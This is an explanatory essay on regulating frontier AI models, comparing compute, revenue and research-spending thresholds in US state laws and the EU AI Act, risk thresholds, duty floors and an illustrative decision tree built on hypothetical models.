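The state laws in California, New York and Illinois use a compute threshold for basic duties and the $500 million revenue threshold for further ones. California also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, which makes splitting up a company less useful as a way to avoid the threshold. The revenue threshold was $100 million in an earlier draft of the California bill, according to the California State Assembly, and legislators raised it in response to opposition.

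Revenue and research spending can give very different results, as four invented companies show.

| Company | Largest training run | Yearly AI research spending | Yearly revenue | State laws | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | 5 × 10²⁶ | $8 billion | $10 billion | All duties | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up | 3 × 10²⁶ | $2 billion | $50 million | Basic duties | Covered |
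| Developer with efficient methods | 8 × 10²⁵ | $3 billion | $2 billion | None | Covered |
| Small company with a distilled model | 4 × 10²⁴ | $50 million | $20 million | None | Not covered |

The start-up shows the weakness of using revenue, because a company can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. New York's original law would have been more likely to cover the start-up. JD Supra reports that this law defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models, and that it exempted university research. Revenue has the advantage that accountants already check it, whereas a company has some freedom to decide which of its costs count as AI research.

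Neither trigger covers the small company in the last row. The usual defence is that small companies could not afford the duties and are unlikely to be at the frontier. California's legislators stated in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and the state may then need another law. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede the same point and say they have no very good answer to it, though they suggest spending heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. New York's original law partly addressed the problem by also covering some cheaper distilled models, but the amendments removed that provision.

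### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives compute and evaluations different roles and adds a third measure, the risk threshold, which limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year of operation.

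Under this scheme, a regulator or company first decides how much risk of a given harm is acceptable. It then models how an AI system could contribute to that harm, and works out which capability would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. That capability becomes the capability threshold. A new model's training compute determines whether it needs close examination, and tests against the capability threshold largely determine whether it needs the safeguards.

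Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform these decisions but not settle them, because the estimates are so unreliable. An invented case shows how large the difficulty is. Suppose society will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a successful biological attack, and that 50 groups attempt one each year. If each group's chance is small, a model may raise it by no more than about

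0.001 ÷ 50 = 0.00002

or 1 in 50,000. The laboratory trial with 153 novices could not have detected an effect thousands of times larger. Evaluators therefore have to test for something they can observe, such as whether a model can guide a novice through a step that normally takes an expert. The risk threshold still forces them to explain why that step matters and how much. Koessler and colleagues think this would make it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing the results. They also warn that a company which has to stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates.

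The Californian law sets a severity level for catastrophic risk but no numerical likelihood, so it has only part of a risk threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers then choose their own capability thresholds, so two companies could follow the law while accepting very different chances of the same disaster.

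The scheme is most likely to fail at the first step, because a model that the compute filter misses never undergoes the capability tests. It also depends on correct assumptions about how harm happens. If analysts assume that an attacker needs help with laboratory work, but the real obstacle is obtaining materials, the developer will test for the wrong capability.

### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

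The AI Act lets the European Commission correct the compute filter in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. It must judge whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists what it should consider: the number of parameters, the data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and tools, and how many people and businesses use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation at the earliest, and must give new reasons.

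Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and it is up to the provider to rebut that presumption. The compute threshold therefore determines who has the burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is regulated as a systemic risk, while one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP stays in the lower tier. This is sensible if models above the threshold are much more likely to be dangerous, because regulators can then spend their limited time on the exceptions.

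Designation is the weaker part of the arrangement because the provider of a model below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission. Officials have to learn that such a model is dangerous from the expert panel, published tests or an incident. If the developer has already released the model's parameters for download, designation may come too late to control the model, though it could still impose duties on the developer. The criterion based on business users can also come too late, since nobody can count users before release.

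### Floors under evaluations

The output floor in banking limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum set of duties that no favourable evaluation can remove:

Duties = the stricter of (what the evaluations call for, the minimum)

California's basic duties apply even if a developer's model passes every test. They include transparency and incident reports, and alerting the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The developer also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff for disclosing serious dangers. In the EU, a developer whose rebuttal succeeds must still meet the lower tier's duties.

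A bank's floor specifies an amount of equity, but the American laws mostly let developers decide what their safety measures contain. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the yearly audits in Illinois check whether a company has complied with its own standards. A company with low standards can therefore pass. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The organization campaigns for stricter federal rules, but the Illinois audits fit its description of the law.

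A floor costs something for every safe model, and the 20 models from the earlier example show how much could be worth paying. Evaluations flagged four models and cleared 16, one of which was dangerous. The floor makes a difference only for those 16, because the flagged models face stricter duties anyway. If missing the dangerous model costs $1 billion and the floor prevents 10% of that harm, for instance because early incident reports let others defend themselves, it saves $100 million. The floor is then worthwhile if it costs less than

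$100 million ÷ 16 = $6.25 million

per cleared model. A report and an incident hotline would cost far less than that. A compulsory six-month delay would cost far more, and 15 harmless models would suffer it.

A floor also reduces the reward for a misleading evaluation, as a leverage requirement reduces a bank's reward for understating its risks. A cheap floor reduces it only slightly. If strict safeguards cost a developer $50 million and the floor costs $5 million, passing the tests still saves $45 million. A floor high enough to remove most of that reward would impose almost the same costs on harmless models as on dangerous ones, so developers would gain little by making a model safer.

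### An illustrative decision tree

A fast-and-frugal tree, like the one for banks, can put these parts in order. The tree below is only an illustration, and it starts with the question that takes the least effort to answer. No regulator uses it, and there are no past AI disasters with which to choose its cutoffs, whereas the bank researchers had 42 failures.

1. Is the model's training compute within a factor of ten of the largest known run, did the model learn mainly from the outputs of another model that is, or does its developer spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research? If none of these is true, only ordinary law applies, unless the regulator designates the model. If any is true, the developer has the minimum duties and the regulator asks the next question.
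2. Have tests found a dangerous capability? If so, the model needs strict safeguards before release. If not, the regulator goes on.
3. Have independent testers with full access to the model ruled out such a capability? If so, the minimum duties are enough. If not, the model needs provisional safeguards and a new test within three months.

Suppose the largest known run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the moving threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows the tree's results for three hypothetical models and compares those results with existing law.

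| | Large, weak model | Small distilled model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Compute of the model it learned from | None | 2 × 10²⁶ | None |
| Developer's yearly AI research spending | $400 million | $50 million | $8 billion |
| Test results | Testers rule out dangerous capabilities | Testers find that it can break into well-defended networks | Inconclusive |
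| Question 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Question 3 | Yes | Not reached | No |
| **Result** | **Minimum duties** | **Strict safeguards** | **Provisional safeguards** |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frontier model under the state laws | No | No | Yes |

The compute filter wrongly flags the large, weak model, but the tree corrects most of the error. The developer pays for the tests and meets the minimum duties but faces no restrictions. In the EU, the developer would have the upper tier's duties unless it persuaded the Commission to remove them.

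The small distilled model enters the tree only because of the model it learned from. A rule based on its own compute or its developer's spending would have let it through untested. But this clause also brings in every weak model distilled from a powerful one, and someone has to test them all. It relies on developers to answer honestly. A developer that secretly copied a rival's model could answer no to the first question, and the regulator would have no reason to look further. The clause would also miss an equally dangerous small model that owed its abilities to better data or training methods instead of a teacher. Only designation could then bring the model in. Liability law would still apply, and Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts could use training compute as evidence of whether harm was foreseeable, but for a model this small that evidence would favour the developer.

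The third question matters most for the frontier model, whose tests might be as hard to interpret as METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. A tree that stopped after the second question would treat the failure to find a danger as proof of safety. The third question gives the developer a reason to let outsiders test the model properly, because clear evidence of safety lifts the restrictions.

The provisional safeguards could become permanent if testers can never rule out a danger in the most capable models. Every frontier model would then remain under the same safeguards, and the evaluations would add nothing to the compute filter. To prevent this, the safeguards could expire after the second test unless the regulator decides that the probability of danger is still high enough to justify them. The regulator would have to estimate that probability without a record of similar cases and defend the estimate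 to a developer that was losing money every week.
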